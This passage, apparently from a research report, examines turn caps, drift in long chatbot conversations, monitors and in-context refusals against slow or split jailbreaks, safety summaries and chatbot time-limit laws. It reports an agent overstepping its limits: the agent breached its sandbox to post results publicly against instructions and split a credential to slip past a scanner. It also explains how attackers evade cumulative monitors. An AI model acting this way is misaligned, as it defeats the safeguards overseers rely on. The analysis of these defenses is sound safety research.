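where $\Lambda_t$ is the risk score for turn $t$ and $\kappa$ is the average score in harmless conversations. In a harmless chat the total stays near zero. In a slow attack it climbs until it reaches a threshold and raises an alarm.

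Suppose, for illustration, that each turn of an attack scores 0.6 above the harmless average and that the alarm threshold is 4. The outcome depends on which of the two histories a five-turn cap clears.

| Policy | Past turns the model can read | When the alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | All | Turn 7 |
| Cap clears the model's history and the monitor's total | At most 4 | Never; the total peaks at 3.0 |
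| Cap clears only the model's history | At most 4 | Turn 7, the second turn of the second session |

If the cap clears both the conversation and the monitor's total, it protects the attacker from detection. The attacker loses their groundwork every five turns but can continue indefinitely without triggering an alert. The company can avoid this by keeping the monitor's total when it resets the conversation.

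A lasting record harms ordinary users who are wrongly suspected, because the suspicion follows them into the next session. If a product combined such a record with the permanent refusals in Ma and colleagues' system, someone flagged by mistake could no longer escape the refusals by starting a new chat. People who clear a conversation may also assume that the company has stopped using it.

A record that covers one account can still miss an attack spread over several. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard monitor that reads one agent's context at a time. The monitor caught nearly all cyberattacks within a single context, but only about 20% of those divided among separate accounts. Resets would not have hindered the divided attacks, because each agent already started with a fresh context.

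Brown and colleagues' alternative monitor groups similar requests from all accounts. Once a group contains enough suspicious material, a second model reads the most suspicious parts together and decides whether they belong to one attack. This method detected the divided attacks about 30% earlier than the standard monitor and added almost no delay for 99% of traffic. Its advantage shrank as the researchers added more harmless traffic. They also cite a real operation against about 30 targets, which Anthropic identified by piecing together evidence from separate agent sessions.

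Grouping similar requests doesn't establish who sent them. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that a group of related requests could come from one attacker with many accounts or from several unrelated people. It argues that earlier successes with this kind of monitoring depended on the monitor having access to the attackers' shared history. *TwinGate* (2026), however, reports that its detector outperformed others on attacks split across requests, even when it couldn't trace the requests to individuals. Microsoft would have had the same problem with people who used Bing Chat without an account, because their five-turn sessions were hard to link to one another.

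### Adding a safety example

An alternative is to leave the history in place and counteract its effect. Chen and colleagues do this by adding a short harmful request, followed by a refusal, to the end of a many-shot prompt. They use the same example for every model and attack.

They explain the defense by comparing examples in a prompt to small steps of training. In two small models, each added harmful example moved the internal representation of a fixed harmful question further from other harmful questions and closer to harmless ones. By 16 examples it was among the harmless ones. The refusal is supposed to push it back:

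$$\Delta Z \approx \Delta Z_{\text{harm}}+\Delta Z_{\text{safe}}.$$

Here $\Delta Z$ is the total shift in the question's representation, and the other two terms are the shifts due to the harmful examples and the refusal. The equation is an approximation, and the evidence that the defense works is stronger than the evidence for this explanation of why it works.

Chen and colleagues tested the defense against four attack methods, two of which work through gradual conversation. On Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the attacks' average success rate from 76.7% to 2.8%, while two methods that retrained the model reduced it only to 33.3% and 30.3%. The defense also remained effective as the number of harmful examples rose from 32 to 256.

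The position of the refusal made a large difference. On one set of requests, the many-shot attack succeeded 63.5% of the time without a defense, 58.0% with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the end. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) gives some independent support for this kind of defense. In that study, adding four safety examples reduced average attack success to below 10% across three families of models.

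The measured drawbacks were small compared with losing the conversation. The extra exchange added about 0.05 seconds per reply, and Llama's average score on seven tests of usefulness fell from 33.9 to 33.6. Wrongful refusals hardly changed in three of four comparisons, but in the fourth they doubled, from 1.6% to 3.2% of harmless questions.

The results against gradual conversations are almost too good. The attacks' success rate fell to 0.0% in all 16 combinations of model, attack and test set, including one in which the attack had succeeded every time against undefended GPT-4o. The replies were judged by an automated classifier, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge can make mistakes. They also left broader tests with adaptive attackers for future work, so the defense may be less effective against someone who knows about the added refusal.

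## Records from other deployed chatbots and agents

OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that their chatbots can stop following their instructions in long conversations. Most of the measures they describe either add something to the conversation or shorten it so that it can continue, and none caps the number of turns as Bing did.

### OpenAI's statement of August 2025

On August 26, 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking over months of conversations. OpenAI later denied responsibility in court.

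OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the same day, mentioned "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming any. The company wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." For example, ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that breaks its rules.

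This failure differs from Bing's because a user in crisis may welcome the harmful reply, while Bing's hostility was obvious to users. The statement is credible because OpenAI had little to gain from making it on the day of the lawsuit. But the company didn't say how often the safeguards failed or how long the conversations were when they did.

OpenAI said it was strengthening safeguards in long conversations and looking for ways to make them work across separate ones, so that the model would still respond appropriately if someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and later started another. A short turn cap would make it harder to maintain safeguards across chats. Under Bing's first cap, if someone had mentioned suicide in turn 1 and asked an ambiguous question in turn 6, the chatbot would no longer have had access to the first message.

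A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying. The user doesn't have to start again when the model changes.

### The October 2025 figures

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3 and published results on October 27 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). To test long chats, it created conversations based on real-world scenarios and selected ones likely to make a model fail. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in them. OpenAI also wrote in a caption that the new model's safety "holds up better" in long conversations where users ask for self-harm or suicide instructions.

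The meaning of 95% depends on what OpenAI counted as one trial, which its text doesn't specify. If a trial was a whole conversation, fewer than one in 20 of these difficult conversations failed. If it was a single reply, and failures were independent, a conversation with 20 such replies had up to a 64% chance of at least one failure. The text also doesn't specify how many turns counted as a long conversation.

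Choosing difficult cases makes a model look worse than it is in ordinary use, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Choosing cases this way can also exaggerate an improvement. If two models each fail on 10% of cases, but on different ones, a test made up only of the first model's failures would score the first model at 0% and the second at 100%, although neither is safer overall.

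OpenAI's tests had some of the same bias, though they were less extreme. The company built them around cases where its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses", according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a new test of conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3% for the August model to 92.6% for the October one. The gains were much smaller on two existing self-harm tests, from 87.4% to 93.3% and from 80.5% to 89.0%.

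The addendum compares the two models on 13 categories of forbidden content, as well as on jailbreaks, images and factual accuracy. None of its tables covers conversation length, so the claim about long chats has less public support than the rest of the October results.

### Safety summaries

OpenAI described a way to carry warnings between chats in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published on May 14, 2026. It calls them safety summaries, and they work in four steps:

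1. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or intent to harm others.
2. The system keeps the note for a limited time.
3. If a later conversation raises a serious safety concern, the system can supply the relevant note to ChatGPT.
4. ChatGPT takes the note into account, for example by calming the conversation down, refusing harmful details or suggesting a safer alternative.

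Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note, how much earlier context to include and how long the model should consider it. The announcement doesn't give a retention period.

After an ordinary reset, the first reply depends only on the system prompt $s$ and the new message $u_1$, leaving aside any search results. A safety summary adds a note $m$:

$$p(a_1 \mid s, u_1) \quad\longrightarrow\quad p(a_1 \mid s, m, u_1).$$

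OpenAI restores a little of the earlier history so that the model can take account of what the user said before, whereas Microsoft cleared the history because old text was making the model's replies worse. The two methods address different failures, so a product could use both, for example by deleting a transcript full of hostile replies but keeping a note that the user had talked about suicide.

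OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations in which the danger became clear only over time. It measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. The last column of the table is calculated from the reported gains. If a gain of 50% means 1.5 times as many safe responses, as the calculation requires, the starting rate can't have been above 67%.

| Test | Type of case | Reported gain | Highest possible starting rate |
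|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% |
| One long conversation | Harm to others | 16% | 86% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | Suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | Harm to others | 52% | 66% |

OpenAI published no rates from before or after the update. If "improved by 50%" means that the share of intended responses rose by half, then at least a third of the responses to suicide and self-harm cases in long conversations were not the intended ones before the update. That is hard to reconcile with the "over 95%" reported in October, since a score of 95% can't rise by half. The May test was probably harder, or "improved by 50%" meant something else, such as half as many failures. Either way, the two announcements can't be read as a single record of progress.

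The results also combine the effects of two changes, the summaries and the retraining of ChatGPT to recognize warning signs, which OpenAI made at the same time. In a single long conversation, the model normally has access to the earlier messages, so most of that gain probably came from the training. The summaries should matter more across separate conversations, where the model would otherwise have no access to the earlier one. A test with the new training but without the summaries would separate the two effects.

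In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because an inaccurate note about self-harm could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later chats. The announcement mentions no way for users to see or correct a note. In everyday conversations, people had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes. That is reassuring about typical users but offers little evidence about the few who have an inaccurate note.

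### Reminders in long Claude chats

In autumn 2025, Anthropic wrote in the system prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 that "Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations." To address this, the company attaches reminders to the end of the user's message. Claude is supposed to follow them if they are relevant and otherwise continue as normal.

The reminder is aimed at drift. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) includes a sentence, added in January 2026, that says the reminder exists to help Claude remember its instructions. Anthropic was still using the reminder in July, according to the prompt in its *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026).

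The placement is sensible, since in earlier experiments repeating the system prompt before the user's messages reduced drift, and an example of a refusal protected a model best when it came at the end of the input. But those experiments used different models and text. The July prompt doesn't include the reminder's wording or the conversation length at which it appears, so outsiders can't easily reproduce it.

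Putting the reminder in the user's message also lets users forge one. Anthropic tells Claude that genuine reminders never loosen its restrictions, and that it should be cautious about tagged text in a user's message. If Claude follows this rule, a forged reminder can make it stricter but not more permissive.

Two other rules in the July prompt only work if Claude can read earlier messages, which a reset would erase. Anthropic instructs Claude to judge the combined output of a conversation when someone might be assembling a weapon design in small steps. After refusing a request over child safety concerns, Claude must also treat later requests in the same conversation with extreme caution.

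### Ending abusive chats

Anthropic also lets some models end a conversation. According to *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025), the company developed the feature mainly out of concern for the model's possible welfare, though it is also relevant to safety. Anthropic is "highly uncertain" whether Claude has any moral status. In tests before its release, Claude Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and tended to end harmful conversations in simulations when it could.

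Claude may end a chat only when the user asks it to or, as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect an abusive user have failed. The user can't send further messages in that chat but can open a new one immediately. They can also edit an earlier message and continue from there, which Anthropic allows so that people don't lose important long conversations.

Unlike a turn cap, this feature responds to what people write, so it shouldn't interrupt a long and friendly chat. But it does little to stop a determined attacker, who can edit an earlier message and keep the groundwork laid before it. The feature is meant to spare the model a distressing exchange, so it doesn't need to prevent this.

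Anthropic directs Claude not to end a chat when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, whereas Microsoft's Copilot disengages from such conversations. Neither company has published a comparison of user outcomes under the two policies.

### Summaries in place of a forced new chat

Until November 2025, long conversations in the Claude apps could stop abruptly. The news report *Anthropic introduces cheaper, more powerful, more efficient Opus 4.5 model* attributes this to users reaching the 200,000-token context window, even when they hadn't used up their session or weekly allowance. At 500 tokens per turn, that window holds about 400 turns, or 80 times Bing's first cap.

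Anthropic replaced this stop with compaction. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, long conversations "no longer hit a wall" because Claude summarizes earlier context as needed. The news report adds that the change applied to all current Claude models in the apps.

The old stop was a capacity limit that in effect capped conversations at a very high number of turns, and removing it was a convenience for users. Anthropic didn't present the limit or its removal as a safety measure.

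### An instruction against prolonging chats

Anthropic has also tried to influence how long people keep talking to Claude. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares a leaked prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 with the one for Fable 5.0. A paragraph in the older prompt told Claude not to encourage continued engagement, ask the person to keep talking or repeatedly offer to continue. The newer prompt omits it.

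Breunig suggests that the instruction may have made endings too abrupt or, less charitably, reduced use of the product. The deletion fits both explanations. The published Opus 5 prompt from July doesn't contain the paragraph either, though it instructs Claude not to ask people to stay once they are ready to leave.

That doesn't prove Anthropic dropped the instruction everywhere. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that, for current models, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that it doesn't publish on those pages.

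### Memory that survives a reset

Claude has separate settings for searching past chats and for generating memory from them. If either is on, material from an old conversation can enter a new one. When that material includes Claude's replies, it can bring back the text that the user started a new chat to avoid.

OpenAI's results with safety summaries are some evidence that a short note can have a large effect. The update increased safe responses across separate conversations by 39 to 52%, although some of that gain may have come from training. The summaries were meant to make the model more careful, whereas *From Preference Data to Personalization* found that stored profiles made models more likely to agree with the user's mistakes.

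If a stored summary shows that Claude already helped with the first half of a dangerous project, the model may treat the second half as approved. An attacker who gets one harmful answer can then benefit from it after a reset. In its July prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to stop even if a summary of an earlier session shows it helping, because "past assistance is not authorization".

What the product stores therefore matters as much as whether it stores anything. The leaked Fable 5.1 prompt, as Breunig shows, treats income, account balances and debts as sensitive, but allows Claude to store rent payments, budgets and the name of someone's bank. These are privacy rules, and they would not stop the chatbot from storing a false belief it had encouraged.

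Claude users can turn off past-chat search and memory. They can also save personal preferences about tone and features, which are separate from those two settings. Opening a new chat, the equivalent of clicking Bing's broom icon, is no longer enough to get a session as close to blank as possible. A user would first need to turn off both search and memory and clear any saved preferences.

A blank session can endanger someone in crisis because it removes the warning signs along with the unwanted material. OpenAI tries to avoid this by keeping safety summaries separate from its general personalization and long-term memory, so that it can keep a warning without keeping the user's whole profile.

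### Agents that forget instructions

A turn cap is nearly useless for an agent that works alone. A user may send one message and leave the agent running for hours. This counts as a single turn, even though the agent keeps adding its reasoning, commands and results to the history.

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, OpenAI described problems with such an agent. The agent ran on an internal model built to work independently for very long periods, which had earlier disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had missed, and it paused access.

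In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a vulnerability in the sandbox meant to block outside access, then posted the results publicly.

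The model had two conflicting instructions and may have chosen the wrong one rather than forgotten the instruction to use Slack. OpenAI attributes the incident to the model's persistence, because earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them. A reset would have helped only if the long history had weakened the effect of the Slack instruction and the new session repeated it.

OpenAI did find a separate problem, that its models were "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts" (long runs). Training a model to remember its instructions kept it aligned for longer. This is OpenAI's clearest acknowledgement that drift affects agents as well as chats. The company gave no figures for how much the models forgot, when they began to forget, or how much the training helped.

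OpenAI's other main remedy was a monitor that reads the agent's whole sequence of actions. It had found that steps that looked acceptable individually could add up to something it would never have approved. In one run, a security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later, so the credential was never scanned whole.

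The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let it continue if the alarm was false. Like a turn cap, it interrupts the work, but it does so in response to the agent's behavior rather than after a set number of turns. It also needs the full record, so any reset would have to preserve it.

OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low in severity. One of those was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it hadn't timed out, so the low rating seems to reflect what happened more than what could have happened. The replays were also imperfect because the model didn't necessarily attempt the same action again.

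After restoring limited access, OpenAI reported several weeks without serious circumvention of the safeguards. It did not say how many sessions or hours this covered, and it could report only incidents it noticed.

### A fresh start with notes

Anthropic's engineers tried a more useful kind of reset than Bing's for long programming tasks. The agent writes a file describing the state of the work and the next steps. The software then clears the context and starts a new agent, which reads the file and continues. An Anthropic engineer compared this method with compaction.

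The reset solved a problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the engineers called "context anxiety", in which the model tended to finish its work too early as it approached what it treated as its token limit. Compaction shortened the history but didn't reliably stop this, while a clean context did. This finding is an engineer's judgment from building software with the model, and it doesn't include a score for each method.

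Resets also made the software more complicated, used extra tokens and slowed each run. Their success depended on the notes, since the new agent had no other record of the earlier work.

When Anthropic switched to Claude Opus 4.5, the early finishing largely disappeared. The engineer removed the resets and ran the agent in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes the old resets as "dead weight" that could now hold the model back. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives the same example but refers to the earlier work, so it isn't separate confirmation.

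This case closely parallels Bing's, but the reason the restriction ended is better documented. Anthropic identified a fault in one model, added resets to control it, then checked whether the next model still had the fault.

The engineer also learned to remove one component at a time, which made each component's effect clearer. A first attempt to simplify the whole system at once had failed to match its original performance and made it hard to tell which parts mattered.

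### How much the notes and summaries keep

Engineers can combine several methods, each of which preserves different information.

| Method | What the agent can read afterwards | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reset with notes | A handoff file and whatever the agent opens next | Anything missing from the notes is lost |
| Compaction | A summary of the earlier work | Exact details often disappear |
| Clearing tool results | The conversation and a record of each tool call, with only the latest results | The agent must repeat a call to see an old result |
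| Memory folder | The current context and any saved files it opens | The model must choose what to save |

*Context engineering* (He, 2026) demonstrated compaction with an agent that compared eight documents on aging research, totaling about 329,000 tokens. The agent's context reached 335,279 tokens without compaction but peaked at 169,164 with it. In the compacted run, a summary of about 2,800 tokens then replaced the earlier turns.

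He then searched the summary for six facts and found all three main ones, such as the typical lifespan of a laboratory worm, but none of the three obscure figures from the documents' appendices. He ran the test only once, and the check only looked for matching text, so a search for "18", the worm's lifespan in days, could have matched an unrelated number.

Safety restrictions can get lost in the same way, as Wang and colleagues found with their email agent. Anthropic lets developers replace the default summarizing instructions, so they could require the summary to keep every restriction. But custom instructions replace the default ones completely, so a developer who adds a line about safety must also ask for everything else the agent needs.

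The quality of compaction varies by model. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, no matter how much compaction Anthropic allowed. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The newer models were also better at many other things, so these scores don't isolate the quality of their summaries.

In a more informative comparison within one model, giving Sonnet 4.5 a folder for saving notes raised its accuracy on a related test from 60.4% to 67.2%. This shows that written notes can help, though the comparison didn't test them directly against compaction.

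Models also differ in what they write down. When Anthropic had models play Pokémon, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 31 note files after 14,000 steps, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had ten organized files, had recorded lessons from its failures, and had won three gym badges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have lost much more in a context reset, because its notes were a poor substitute for the history.

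### Changing models and missing comparisons

Anthropic says in its launch posts that newer models need less help. It says Opus 4.6 tracks information over hundreds of thousands of tokens "with less drift" on tasks with long documents, and that Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens. These are advertisements, but the removal of resets for Opus 4.5 gives the general claim some support and shows that a limit that helped one model can become unnecessary within months.

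In October 2025, OpenAI estimated from real traffic that unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm had fallen by 65% as it introduced a new model and additional safeguards. Around that time, it had also expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent some conversations to safer models and added break reminders. The estimate covers the combined effect of these changes, and OpenAI didn't break it down by conversation length.

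Finding the relevant conversations is also difficult. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages, or five in every 10,000, contained signs of suicidal thinking. A detector that found all five but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other messages would also pick up about ten harmless ones, so two thirds of the sample would be irrelevant. A small change in the detector could then change the measured rate of bad replies even if the chatbot stayed the same.

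OpenAI had clinicians review more than 1,800 responses, and they agreed with one another about which were good 71 to 77% of the time. The company warned that later measurements might not be comparable to earlier ones as its methods changed.

A randomized comparison would avoid some of these problems. Anthropic could leave its reminder out of a random share of long chats about coding or travel, then check how often Claude broke its instructions with and without the reminder. Microsoft's control group for Bing's tone settings shows that companies can run such tests on a live product. Withholding a safeguard from people who might be suicidal would be much harder to justify. For them, a company could compare two promising safeguards, or replay past conversations with and without each one before changing what users receive.

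## What limits cost users, and whether time limits change use

### How much use a cap cuts off

Microsoft published two figures in defense of its five-turn cap, but neither gives the share of conversations that went past the fifth turn, which the cap would have cut short.

The figure of 1% for conversations with 50 or more messages also understates how much use was in long chats. Suppose 990 of every 1,000 conversations average three turns and the other ten run to 25 turns. The short ones contain 2,970 turns and the long ones 250, so the long 1% hold

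$$\frac{250}{2{,}970+250}\approx 8\%$$

of all turns. A five-turn cap would remove 20 turns from each long conversation, or about 6% of the total. It could also affect more than 1% of people. Someone who starts 100 conversations, each with a 1% chance of running long, has a 63% chance of at least one long conversation. In practice, a smaller group of people probably has most of them.

Microsoft later had the data to fill this gap. *It’s About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 37.5 million Copilot conversations from January to September 2025, but it reported their topics, devices and times of day, not their length. It mentions only that short, vague exchanges such as "Hi Copilot" were common early in the year and then became much rarer. Health was the most common topic on phones at every hour of the day, and asking for advice was the second most common purpose overall.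 A cap on Copilot today would therefore interrupt many personal conversations as well as searches.

Public collections of chats do report conversation length. According to *ThoughtTrace* (2026), over 60% of conversations in WildChat and 67% in LMSYS-Chat-1M consist of a single exchange. The median conversation in the study's own collection has eight messages, or four turns. The 142,808 shared conversations in *ShareChat* (2025) averaged 4.62 turns. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) breaks down a sample of these conversations by product.

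For three of the products, the mean and median are enough to calculate the minimum share of turns that a five-turn cap would cut. The shared ChatGPT conversations have a median of three turns and a mean of 7.5. At least half ended by the third turn, so even if all the others reached the fifth, the first five turns would contribute at most $0.5\times3+0.5\times5=4$ turns to the mean. At least 3.5 of every 7.5 turns, or 47%, therefore came after the fifth.

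| Conversations | Mean turns | Median turns | Share of turns after the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareChat: Gemini | 11.2 | 3 | At least 64% |
| ShareChat: ChatGPT | 7.5 | 3 | At least 47% |
| ShareChat: Grok | 6.2 | 3 | At least 35% |
| ShareChat: Perplexity | 1.6 | 1 | Unknown |
| WildChat | 3.3 | 2 | Unknown |

So a five-turn cap can leave most conversations untouched and still remove about half of all use. The percentages are probably too high for ordinary use, because people tend to share their longer and more interesting chats. Perplexity, an AI search engine, is the closest of these products to Bing Chat in 2023, and its typical conversation was one question and one answer. The WildChat figures conflict, because if over 60% of chats have one turn, the median must be one, not two. The two studies probably used different subsets.

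Customer service chats are also short. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) examined 4,000 real conversations and found that 24.3% had only one customer message. The median was three messages and the 95th percentile was ten, so a cap of ten turns would have interrupted at most about 5% of the conversations.

The same study ran simulated conversations with a hard limit of eight turns, and 25.2% of them ended at exactly eight. The share of conversations that end at the limit is a simple sign of how often a cap cuts people off. Microsoft could have counted the sessions that ended at exactly five turns in the week after February 17, which would have been a better measure of the cap's burden on users than either figure it published. Simulated users would have been a poor substitute, because in this study they wrote much longer messages than real customers (a median of 111 words against 19) and continued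 for twice as many turns.

### What users lose when a chat ends

A cap barely inconveniences users when each question stands alone. Someone who asks for a train time and then for a restaurant can start a new chat between the two, which may even improve the second answer. But even searching can require a longer chat, as testers told Microsoft after the first cap. A search for a used car, for instance, may take several rounds of narrowing by price, size and fuel, and each round relies on the ones before.

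The loss is larger when later turns depend on earlier ones. A writer on the fourth revision of a cover letter can copy the latest draft into a new chat, but the chatbot no longer has the reasons for earlier changes and may reverse those changes. In coding, the user has to supply the current files, error messages and failed fixes again. A chatbot tutor no longer has a record of which step the student keeps getting wrong, so it may explain everything again from the beginning.

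Zhamatix, a Copilot user, called the message announcing the limit "incredibly annoying". In the same thread, Prof_Snajix wrote in November 2025 that it was usually impossible to get back to the original conversation. They wanted Copilot to offer to copy much of the chat into a Word file when the limit was close. They also pointed out that, in academic work, parts of one answer can prompt more valuable questions, and a cap interrupts this process.

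Neither complaint shows how common the problem was, because people who finish a task without trouble rarely post about it. Prof_Snajix also didn't say which version of Copilot it was, and Microsoft had lifted the turn cap for licensed businesses 19 months earlier.

Some of this loss comes from the product's design rather than the cap itself. A company can clear the model's context while letting the user open, search and export the old conversation. A warning two or three turns before the end would also give people time to save their work.

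A daily cap is harder to work around than a per-conversation limit, since opening a new chat doesn't help. Waiting until the next day is a minor inconvenience for someone with a casual question but a serious one for a student with a deadline.

### Carrying work into a new chat

Users usually get around a session cap by asking the chatbot for a summary and pasting it into a new chat. This worked well in the experiment where the new chat contained the whole task, but a summary can leave things out, and people often use a chatbot because they don't know a subject well enough to notice what is missing.

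Restating the task also uses up part of the allowance. If it takes one turn, it uses $1/n$ of every session after the first under a cap of $n$ turns, which is 20% at five turns and about 3% at 30. With a five-turn cap, a job that needs 21 productive turns would take five sessions, or 25 turns in all, which was half of Bing's first daily allowance.

Users can avoid the extra turn by putting the summary and the next question in the same message, but Bing's original limit of 2,000 characters per message (about 500 tokens) made this difficult. If each turn used 500 tokens, a full session was five times as long as the longest message a user could send, so users had to condense their work heavily, without help from the product.

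Limits cause a different problem for people who talk to a chatbot about their feelings. A user who has just described a bereavement or an assault would have to tell the story again to continue, and some will not want to.

### Character.AI's limits on teenagers

Time limits became more common in 2025, as families sued chatbot companies over harm to young users. On October 29, 2025, Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters, announced that it would end open-ended chats for people under 18 by November 25. The company told Fortune (2025) that until then it would limit them to two hours of chat per day and gradually lower that limit.

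The two-hour limit was therefore a way to taper off use before a ban, which suggests the company wanted to avoid an abrupt cutoff. According to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, teenagers can still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. Its page also lists a two-hour daily limit, which either covers these features or is left over from the transition.

Child-safety advocates praised the change, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would verify ages and whether the ban would address chatbots' broader harms. Teenagers can keep full access if they pass as adults, or they can move to another chatbot. Neither Fortune nor eSafety reports whether teenagers' total chatbot use or distress changed as the limit fell.

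### Reminders and time limits in law

California, New York and China have passed rules on how long people talk to companion chatbots, systems that can sustain an emotional relationship with a user. The rules differ in whom they cover and whether they stop the conversation or only interrupt it with a notice.

| Rule | Who it covers | Interval | What must happen | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
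| California, SB 243 | Users the company knows are minors | At least every 3 hours | A reminder to take a break and that the chatbot is AI | In force, but SB 1119 deletes it |
| California, SB 1119 | Users under 18 | 1 hour per session, 2 hours per day | Chat stops, unless a parent has changed the limit | Signed; applies from July 1, 2027 |
| New York, section 1702 | All users of AI companions | At the start (at most once a day), then at least every 3 hours | A notice that the user is not communicating with a human | In force |
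| China, Article 18 | Users who show signs of excessive dependence | Every 2 consecutive hours | A reminder of how long the user has been on | In force since July 15, 2026 |

California's governor signed the state's first rule, SB 243, in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025). The law requires a reminder but doesn't stop users from dismissing it and continuing to chat.

The state replaced it with a stricter law in September 2026, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The law passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing, supported the law, according to Lecher (2026), *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

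GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text. By default, a company must limit a child to one hour per continuous session and two hours per day across all its companion chatbots. Only a parent can change these settings, and if the child's account isn't linked to a parent's, nobody can. A company that chooses not to determine users' ages must apply the limits to each user until it knows that user is an adult. A negligent violation can cost up to $5,000 per affected child, and an intentional one up to $15,000.

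The law doesn't define a continuous session or say how long a break must last before a new session starts. A child might be able to use the whole daily allowance with a pause of a few minutes in the middle. The daily limit is stricter, but it applies to each company separately, so a child with two companies' apps could have four hours a day.

At one turn a minute, a one-hour limit also allows 60 turns, twice Bing's highest cap. It therefore does little to prevent drift, which the law addresses in a separate provision on memory.

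The law requires companies to turn off persistent memory for children by default. It defines persistent memory as using past conversations in future ones. There are two exceptions for users aged 16 and 17. They can reopen and continue a stored conversation, as long as the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. A company can also turn on memory for them if it has effective safeguards against "degradation" of its safety measures. One example in the law is "research-backed technical controls, including limits on multiturn conversations".

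This comes close to recognizing in law the idea behind Bing's cap, though the law sets no number of turns and cites none of the research. The exception for stored conversations covers only those 16 and older, so it seems a 15-year-old would normally get both a time limit and a fresh start, while a 17-year-old could return the next day to the same transcript.

For the first half of 2027, California may require neither the old three-hour reminder nor the new time limits. The new limits start on July 1, 2027, but the section that deletes the reminder has no start date of its own, and California laws usually take effect on January 1 of the year after they pass.

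New York's rule is weaker but covers adults too. *Section 1702* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human, and doesn't mention a break. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 per day for violations, but users can't sue under the law, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

China's rules, as summarized in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), require pop-up reminders when a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction. Minors may use only a special mode with time limits, and companies can't offer them virtual partners or family members. Companies must let users leave easily and can't prolong a conversation once a user asks to stop. The usual fine for serious violations is 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and the upper end is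 roughly what New York can seek per day.

The Chinese rules exclude customer service, question answering and work assistants, so they would probably not have covered Bing Chat as a search tool. California's definition is broader. Legislative staff wrote in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) that general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also count as companions.

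### Whether limits reduce use or dependence

No published randomized trial seems to have tested whether break reminders or time limits on a chatbot reduce use, dependence or distress. Lawmakers chose intervals of one, two and three hours without evidence that any of them works better than the others.

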